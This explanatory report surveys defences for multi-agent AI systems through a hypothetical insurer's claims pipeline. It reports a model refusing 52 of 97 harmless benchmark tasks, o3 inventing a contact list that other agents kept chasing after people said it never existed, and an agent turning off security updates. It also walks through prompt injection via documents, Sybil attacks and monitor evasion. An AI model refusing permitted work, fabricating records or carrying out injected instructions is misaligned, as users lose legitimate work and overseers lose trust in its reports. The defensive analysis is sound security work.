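|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, without refused tasks | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

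Peters-Gill and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models lose less is only roughly true. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, so its results cover only the other 45. On AssetOpsBench, a second collection with tasks from industrial maintenance, Fable 5 lost 20.5 percentage points under multi-CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 lost only 8.

Most failures happened because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. If the records agent finds that the policyholder has two policies, and the program doesn't provide for that, the agent can't ask which one applies. The experiments ran without rules for individual tool calls, such as a list of permitted recipients. Adding such rules would probably block more tasks.

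### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system from a Microsoft team. FIDES lets the agent choose each step as it goes, but attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. If claims and legal staff may read one file, and claims and medical staff may read another, then only claims staff may read a summary of both:

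{claims, legal} ∩ {claims, medical} = {claims}

Before each tool call, a program checks the labels. It can allow a payment only if the model's request was based solely on trusted data, and a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

On its own, this would stop most claims, because once the driver's letter enters the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, including a legitimate payment order. FIDES therefore keeps the letter in a variable that the planning model can refer to but not read. If the planner needs information from the letter, it can query a separate model whose answer must fit a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes or no can't contain the hidden payment instruction, so the insurer's rules could let that answer through. The driver could still get a false yes by lying about the damage.

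Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without FIDES's rules, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected instructions and FIDES carried out 21. With the rules, neither carried out any. The security therefore comes from the rules, and hiding the data mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under them. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the ordinary agent completed 84% without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's result on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

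An insurer should expect worse results than these, for two reasons. First, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the test used it, whereas an insurer would have to guess which fields an attacker might use. Second, many of the blocked banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Paying a claim based on a letter and a quote is a very similar task, so an employee would have to confirm many of the amounts.

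FIDES may also use more tokens than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the unprotected agent's token count. The FIDES version added 29.6 times that count because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

### Fixed limits on which agent may call which

CaMeL and FIDES control how data influences a plan. ControlValve, another design from 2025, limits the calls between agents. It draws up a graph of permitted calls, refuses any call outside it, and applies further rules to individual calls.

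Several related designs also define in advance what agents may do. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) describes a closed list of agent and tool pairs, and an agent may use only the tools explicitly paired with it. In *XFlow* (2026), developers declare which steps may follow which, and under what conditions, so that no model has to infer the next step from free text. *Agentproof* (2026) explains how software can check a graph of these steps before any agent runs, for example to confirm that every path to a sensitive tool passes through an approval step. The check is fast because its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

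In the insurer's graph, the intake agent could report only to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator could call the payment agent only after the records agent had confirmed the cover. If the driver's letter contained an instruction for the records agent to email a customer file to an outside address, the system would refuse, because the graph contains no such call. A graph with no route from a file reader to a code-running agent would also have stopped the attacks that used fake error messages to hijack orchestrators. But the graph would not stop a letter with a false date or an inflated quote, because both need only permitted calls.

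The drawback is smaller when the work is predictable. If 50 in every 1,000 claims need a step that nobody foresaw, those 50 go to an employee. Handing off such cases may be acceptable for car door claims, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that researches unusual legal disputes.

Rules outside the model also have to fit the system they protect. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two designs to its own test environment: CaMeL, and Progent, which restricts an agent's tool permissions. Neither clearly made attacks less successful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded more often with Progent (27.1%) than without it (6.5%), and on three of four models Progent cut the share of completed tasks by about two-thirds or more. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptations. Still, an insurer that fits a published design to its existing software may not get the published results.

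### Zero trust across the cloud and the insurer's own servers

If an attacker gets past these rules, the network can still limit what a compromised agent can reach. Older company networks often let a program inside the firewall connect to almost everything else inside. A zero-trust design requires authentication and authorisation for every request, wherever in the network it comes from.

NIST set out the general zero trust model in SP 800-207 (2020). SecurityWeek describes its main parts as an actor requesting access, a resource, and a policy enforcement point between them that allows or denies each request. The actor can be a person or a program, so the model also fits agents. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists factors the decision can consider, including the requester's identity and role, the state of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, and whether the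 behaviour is consistent with past behaviour.

*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023; NIST SP 800-207A) extends this to programs spread over several clouds and a company's own servers. Its design combines gateways, workload identities such as SPIFFE's, and sidecar proxies, small programs that run next to each service and handle its network traffic. The insurer could then apply the same rule to the records agent on its own server and the orchestrator in the cloud. However, the design predates most companies' use of agents, and it can't detect whether a letter is steering an authenticated agent.

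Segmentation divides the network so that each part can reach only what it needs. The insurer could let the intake agent connect to the orchestrator and the model, but not to the payment system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on in a customer-support system. The support agent still relies on a permission check made at start-up, so the attacker can use the agent to manage customer accounts. Because little separates the agents, the attacker then moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

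Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic matter most where an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with outside systems, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal that no agent should have all three at once.

In a multi-agent system, that rule has to apply to connected groups of agents as well as single agents. The insurer's intake agent reads strangers' letters, its records agent reads customer files, and its orchestrator writes to repair firms. No agent needs direct access to all three, but together they have it. The insurer can prevent this combination by letting the orchestrator send only a photograph and a few fixed fields, and only to contracted firms.

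### Gateways as single points of failure

A gateway lets the insurer check and record every call to a model, tool or agent in one place. Yang and colleagues point out that central control can improve visibility but also make a failure of the control system more serious. An attacker who takes over the gateway could change the rules, read the traffic and delete the record.

A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. If the agents can't work without it, claims processing stops for those hours. If they can bypass it when it's down, an attacker only has to overload it to switch off the rules. The insurer can run a second gateway as a backup, but then it has another machine to protect.

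Stopping is the better choice for payments because a claim can wait a few hours. If the payment system also checks its own register of accounts, an attacker who controls the gateway can order payments only to accounts already in the register.

### Human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as system resets or the deletion of important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker can persuade an agent that makes this decision not to ask. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree, though this check would be weak if the agents all relied on the same forged letter. They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the insurer's agents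 should not pay any claims without human approval.

Checking everything takes a lot of time. If the insurer makes 400 payments a day and a careful check takes five minutes, checking them all takes about 33 hours of work a day, which requires at least four full-time employees. If only payments above 2,000 euros or to unusual recipients need approval, and there are 30 of those a day, the work takes two and a half hours. An attacker could then keep each false claim below 2,000 euros, so the insurer would also need to limit the number of small payments and occasionally check some at random.

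Frequent requests for approval can also make approval meaningless. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", and the Frontier Model Forum warns of an "illusion of oversight" when users click through requests without reading them. The Forum adds that reviewing every output becomes impractical when agents work in parallel and influence one another. A design such as *SafeClaw-R* (2026), which runs a check before every step and can ask the user to confirm, therefore needs strict limits on when it asks.

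What the employee sees at each review matters as much as how often the reviews happen. If the screen shows only the orchestrator's summary, the employee may approve the attacker's version of events. The insurer's software should instead show the original letter, the account number from the register and the usual price of a door.

### Detecting a compromise from scattered logs

A false payment leaves traces in several separate logs. The cloud provider logs the orchestrator's calls, the insurer's own servers log the activity of the records and payment agents, and the gateway logs the calls to the model. Each log may look normal on its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent or design choice caused a wrong payment.

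The insurer can link them by giving every claim an identifier that each agent attaches to its calls and notes. The logs should also record what each agent read before it acted, since a list of actions would show the payment but not the letter that prompted it. The agencies recommend unified logs of everything that passes between agents. They also recommend that agents be unable to change the logs, and that a person review any request to delete one before it is carried out. But complete logs are very large and repetitive, and in a claims system they contain the same personal data as the files.

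Yang and colleagues describe software that looks for harmful agents while an attack is happening, using their communication patterns, past behaviour or unusual responses. One design, SAIGuard, predicts how a message would change the receiving agent's state and can block it before delivery. A monitor close to one agent may have detailed information about it but miss an attack spread over several agents, while a central monitor covers more of the system, often in less detail. Either monitor can fail if an attacker controls the data it receives.

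If the payment agent suddenly requests ten customer files, software can automatically reduce the agent's permissions until an employee has investigated. A false alarm would delay honest claims, so it makes sense to pause only payments at first and leave the rest of the system running.

### From containment to recovery

Stopping the attack does not repair what it has already changed. Suppose the driver's letter arrived on Monday, and the intake agent saved the letter's false statements in the memory that all the insurer's agents share. When an employee notices a strange payment on Thursday, the insurer has to do several things.

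1. Quarantine the affected agents. Staff cut them off from other agents and from tools but keep their memory, because they need it for the investigation.
2. Revoke their credentials, including any tokens they passed on. Short-lived tokens may have expired already, but a stolen database password has not.
3. Trace the letter's influence. Staff look for every summary, note, plan and decision that used the letter, or used something derived from it.
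4. Find agents that the compromised ones created. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a register of approved agents, regular comparison with the agents actually running, and no access for any agent that isn't in it.
5. Restore the memory and reopen the affected claims.
6. Check that the repair worked, for example by having the agents process test claims and looking for the false statements in the results.

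Restoring the agents' memory from Sunday night's copy removes the false statements, but if the agents write 500 notes a day, it also removes about 2,000 notes from four days, nearly all of them uncontaminated. Staff can instead delete just the contaminated notes if the system recorded each note's sources. Deletion may still not be enough, because if an agent used the letter and nine uncontaminated files to write a summary, someone has to rewrite it without the letter.

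Staff can easily miss an agent that the orchestrator created on Tuesday. It may have started with its own credentials and a copy of the contaminated memory, and it can write the false statements back after staff have cleaned the shared store. The insurer therefore has to find and stop such agents before it restores anything.

Researchers have tested recovery much less than prevention. The experiments with the LangGraph pipeline, multi-CaMeL and FIDES measured whether attacks succeeded but did not test how to repair a system afterward. Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance across the field. They list a few proposals for repairing memory, and one tool, Agent-BOM, that uses an agent system's records to reconstruct which events depended on which. The government agencies advise companies to rehearse their response to a compromised agent and to keep earlier versions they can restore, but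 report no trials of how well this works.

One likely reason is that recovery is harder to test. A prevention test can end as soon as the attack succeeds or fails. To test recovery, evaluators have to let the attack succeed, give it time to spread through memory and new agents, carry out the repair, and then run the system long enough to see whether the false content returns. This requires persistent memory and a changing set of agents, but nearly all the evaluations in Yang and colleagues' audit kept the set of agents fixed.

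Repairing the system can't undo some of the damage. An outsider who has read a doctor's letter will still know what it says, and the insurer may not get its 1,800 euros back from the bank. The government agencies advise companies to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. The insurer could, for example, hold every agent-approved payment for a day so that staff can still cancel it.

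## Who is responsible when agents and clouds belong to different organisations?

The insurer can delay its own payments and clean its agents' memory, but it can't quarantine the repair firm's agent or change the cloud provider's software. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email to the repair firm leads the insurer to pay 1,800 euros into a thief's account. The model's maker could have trained the model to resist such instructions better. The cloud provider could have set narrower default permissions, the repair firm could have kept strangers' emails away from its agent, and the insurer could have paid only registered accounts. An organisation that could have prevented a loss isn't necessarily responsible for it, and most published guidance deals only with prevention.

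### Three degrees of shared control

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and share infrastructure. In open environments, no authority oversees the agents, and any shared standards are voluntary. The insurer's claims system has links of all three kinds.

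| Tier | Link at the insurer | A possible failure | A control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Between the insurer's own four agents | One agent invents a document and the others treat it as real | Record who created each shared file, and from what evidence | The insurer alone |
| Federated | Between the orchestrator and a contracted repair firm's agent | The two firms use "authorised" in different senses | Define the word in the contract | Both firms together |
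| Open | Between the orchestrator and an unknown repair agent | One attacker poses as many independent firms | Link every registered agent to its owner | Whoever runs the registry |

The invented document comes from a real case in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, while agents there were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Four agents then spent four days searching for the contents, although people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. A record of the file's origin would have shown that an agent had created it without any source. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error.

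The misread word is harder to fix because the insurer can't settle its meaning alone. Its orchestrator might mark a repair "authorised", meaning that the policy covers the damage, while the repair agent treats this as an order to start work. A structured form doesn't help if each side fills in the field correctly by its own definition.

Some federated failures benefit the companies that cause them. If several repair firms let agents set their prices, each agent may learn that rivals follow a price rise and match a cut. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and could not communicate with each other. A repair firm that profits from high prices has little reason to monitor its own agent for this behaviour,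 so the shared rules have to require monitoring. The operator of a repair marketplace could also watch for prices that move together.

In an open environment, an attacker could register 50 invented repair firms that recommend one another, and the orchestrator would count one opinion 50 times. Reid and colleagues call this a Sybil attack. A registry could make such an attack harder by allowing each person only one root credential, but such registries are still immature. Until they improve, the insurer can deal only with contracted repairers. It can still accept a claim from a policyholder's personal agent if its own intake agent only copies information into fixed fields.

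If a vendor runs the agent or its model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the customer as jointly deploying one agent, so using a cloud provider doesn't create a new tier. An insurer that runs all its agents on Amazon's machines would still be under singular governance. That makes sense for deciding who sets the agents' goals, but the two companies still have to divide the security work.

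### Dividing the work among four organisations

The Frontier Model Forum names five groups that have a role in securing agents: developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, external services that agents interact with, and users. It wants the guidance for each group to match the layers that group controls. It does not list cloud providers separately, though they can fill several of these roles. Amazon, for example, hosts agents, supplies a harness and makes models.

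For the insurer's system, the duties could be divided like this:

| Organisation | What it is best placed to do | What it has to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Train the model to give untrusted text less weight, and publish known weaknesses | Deciding which payments are legitimate |
| Cloud provider | Isolate customers from one another, patch the platform, choose safe defaults and supply logs | Deciding what each customer's agents need to do |
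| Insurer | Choose the agents' tasks, permissions and payment limits, monitor them and respond to attacks | Retraining the model or inspecting the repair firm's agent |
| Repair firm | Protect its agent and keys, and report a break-in quickly | Enforcing the insurer's payment rules |

The insurer has the most decisions to make because it chooses what the agents may do.

Resolving a dispute over a false payment would depend on records that the two firms keep separately. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the log of its own agents' actions and that all participants share a log in which any later change is detectable. A signature proves only that the company committed itself to that account, not that the actions happened. But if the repair firm had signed the quote with the new bank details, it could hardly deny later that its agent had sent them. The contract should also specify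 who decides disputes and how long either side has to cancel, since an insurer that discovers an error after the repair can't return the work.

Each company needs someone responsible for each of its agents, and Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent's identity to a named owner. Without that link, investigators may find out which agent made a payment but not who was responsible for the agent's settings, especially if several departments share one account.

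### When a default setting causes the damage

Responsibility is most disputed when a provider sets a default that the customer can change. Two such defaults were AWS's broad role for agents and ServiceNow's automatic grouping of agents. Both companies said their products had behaved as intended.

The providers have a reasonable case. A cloud provider doesn't know whether a customer's agent will sort photographs or manage a database, so it can't work out the right permissions in advance. If the default is too narrow, a trial project fails early, and an impatient developer may grant the agent every permission to get it working. The customer also has the documentation, administrator rights and knowledge of its own business.

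Customers can reply that missing permissions are easier to notice than excess ones. An agent with too few permissions stops with an error, so someone adds what is missing, but one with too many keeps working normally until an attacker uses them. The provider's choice of default also affects many companies at once. If 1,000 customers deploy agents and one in five never reviews the default role, a broad default leaves 200 of them exposed.

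The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies place duties on both vendors and operators. They advise both to apply least privilege and to set safe defaults, so that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person unless configured otherwise.

For new deployments, the customers have the better argument, because a visible error is easier to correct than a hidden one. But even a careful default can't include the insurer's own rules, such as paying only contracted repairers. When a provider narrows a default, both sides need to act on existing deployments. The provider can identify and warn the customers who still have the old role, but only those customers know which permissions their agents use.

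### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance published in May 2026 sorts the dangers of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, the system checks permissions only at start-up, or a supplier's add-on arrives with excessive rights.
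- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, such as turning off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** an error or attack spreads through the connections between agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish which agent or decision caused the result.

The repair payment could involve all five, so the categories work better as a checklist than as a way to assign blame.

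The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend starting with little access and widening it only as tests and experience support doing so. They also advise considering solutions without agents, including dropping a low-value process. Following this advice, the insurer might let an agent sort photographs of car doors but deny it access to doctors' letters.

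The same guidance includes controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. No organisation would need these controls if all of them kept to low-risk tasks, so the agencies may have expected some to take on riskier tasks, or some tasks to turn out riskier than planned.

A month later, the Frontier Model Forum took a more permissive view. It accepts that some users are skilled and risk-tolerant enough to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work, and it stresses the drawbacks of restrictions. For example, withdrawing a permission after every task would protect an inbox but hinder an agent that updates a calendar from that inbox every day. Detailed monitoring can catch a compromised agent but can also intrude on users' privacy. The Forum also thinks fixed rules alone may not balance security and usefulness well, so it would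 add classifiers that detect attacks.

The Forum's members develop AI models and gain when customers use agents more widely. The agencies have the opposite incentive, since they deal with the consequences of attacks but don't lose business when a company gives a task to its staff instead of an agent. Neither document measures how much harm the stricter advice would prevent or how much useful work it would rule out.

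The disagreement depends partly on what counts as low-risk. The agencies suggest classifying each action by its impact, its likelihood and whether someone can reverse it. By those criteria, letting an agent pay a registered repairer up to 2,000 euros could be less risky than letting it read a medical file, if the insurer can still cancel the payment.

Companies may also struggle to assess the risk at all. Conventional approval procedures require a complete list of what a new system will do, and Reid and colleagues report that many agent projects never get past the trial stage because nobody can supply one. Most companies respond by restricting the agent until they can write such a list. For more general agents, Reid and colleagues suggest instead either approving each plan separately or extending an agent's duties as it builds up a record, as with an apprentice. They add that an agent, unlike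 an apprentice, can't be held answerable for its mistakes.

### OWASP's list and NIST's programmes

Security teams often start from a published list of risks. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. OWASP says that more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. That edition, labelled 2026, was still on its website in August 2026.

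In August 2025 NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including multi-agent systems. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing agents, and in February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and authorise their actions. None of these documents is a finished standard.

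The insurer's staff can use OWASP's list as a reminder to ask what happens if someone poisons the claim file. A finished NIST overlay would specify which controls to put in place, in terms that auditors already use. Neither document can certify that the insurer's system is secure.

### How much do the frameworks cover?

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request for information, compares 16 security frameworks. The researchers used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats from a technical description of agent systems. An expert with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed the results, and the researchers organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories. They scored each framework from 1 to 3 on every item and counted an item as covered if it scored at least 2.

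OWASP's agentic security work covered the most threats, 126 of the 193 (65.3%). NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework covered 94 (48.7%). Five threats were not covered by any framework. OWASP also did best on the design phase, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office led on development and operation. An insurer that relied on a single framework would miss many of the listed threats.

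The two lowest average scores were 1.231 for non-determinism, where an agent can act differently on the same input, and 1.340 for data leakage. The lowest possible score is 1, so at most 23.1% of the non-determinism scores and 34% of the data leakage scores can have been 2 or higher. Both issues matter to an insurer that tests its agents before use and sends personal data between them.

The claim in the study's abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category doesn't fit the study's numbers. A framework's overall coverage is the average of its coverage in the nine categories, weighted by their size, so OWASP must have reached at least 65.3% in one of them. Nguyen and colleagues may have used a stricter definition of coverage for that claim.

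Every threat also counts equally in the percentages. The list includes an attacker who submits a dangerous request on a Friday, knowing that the system will approve it automatically before anyone returns on Monday, and an attack on the way a cluster divides its graphics processors among customers, which would matter to far fewer companies. A framework could omit dozens of such specialised threats and still address the attacks the insurer is most likely to face. The study is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for ranking frameworks by the protection they give.

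### What the law requires

None of this guidance binds the insurer. The Australian Signals Directorate says its guidance is general material, not legal advice. FINOS offers its catalogue of risks to financial firms as an industry framework, and warns that one compromised agent can create problems under several sets of regulations.

For an insurer in the European Union, the most directly relevant law on these systems is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers most financial companies, including all but the smallest insurers, and requires them to manage the risks of their computer systems whether or not they use AI. A company that buys cloud services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations under DORA. If a provider's default role exposed customer files, the insurer could try to recover its losses from the provider, but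 it couldn't use the default as an excuse to its supervisor.

DORA also requires the contract with the cloud provider to state where the provider will process data, how it will protect the data and how it will help after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the insurer also needs rights to inspect the provider and a plan for leaving it. A company that accepts a standard online agreement for a model should check that the agreement includes these terms.

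The insurer must send a first notification of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notification. If staff notice an attack at 9:00 on a Monday and classify it as major at 15:00, the first notification is due by 19:00 that day and the fuller report by 19:00 on Thursday. The insurer can meet those deadlines only if the cloud provider and the repair firm supply their logs in time. A single false payment of 1,800 euros would probably not count as major, but the theft of many customers' files could.

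European supervisors can also examine some cloud providers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. This oversight doesn't relieve the insurer of its own duties. The repair firm isn't a financial company and probably isn't a supplier of computer services under DORA, so the insurer has to require prompt incident reports from it in their contract. Both firms must also protect personal data under the EU's general data protection law.

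Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour or output, including through poisoned data and manipulated inputs. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't name car insurance claims, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the insurer's claims agents. If the company also used agents to price health insurance for individuals, Article 15 would apply to them.

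The Act originally set these high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as health insurance pricing. An insurer with such a system should confirm the date in the Act's current text.

Model makers have had separate duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. They must tell companies that build on their models what the models can do and where they fall short. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also protect the models and the infrastructure they run on, and report serious incidents. These duties could help the insurer choose a model and learn about its weaknesses, but they don't make the model's maker responsible for checking where the payment agent sends the 1,800 euros.
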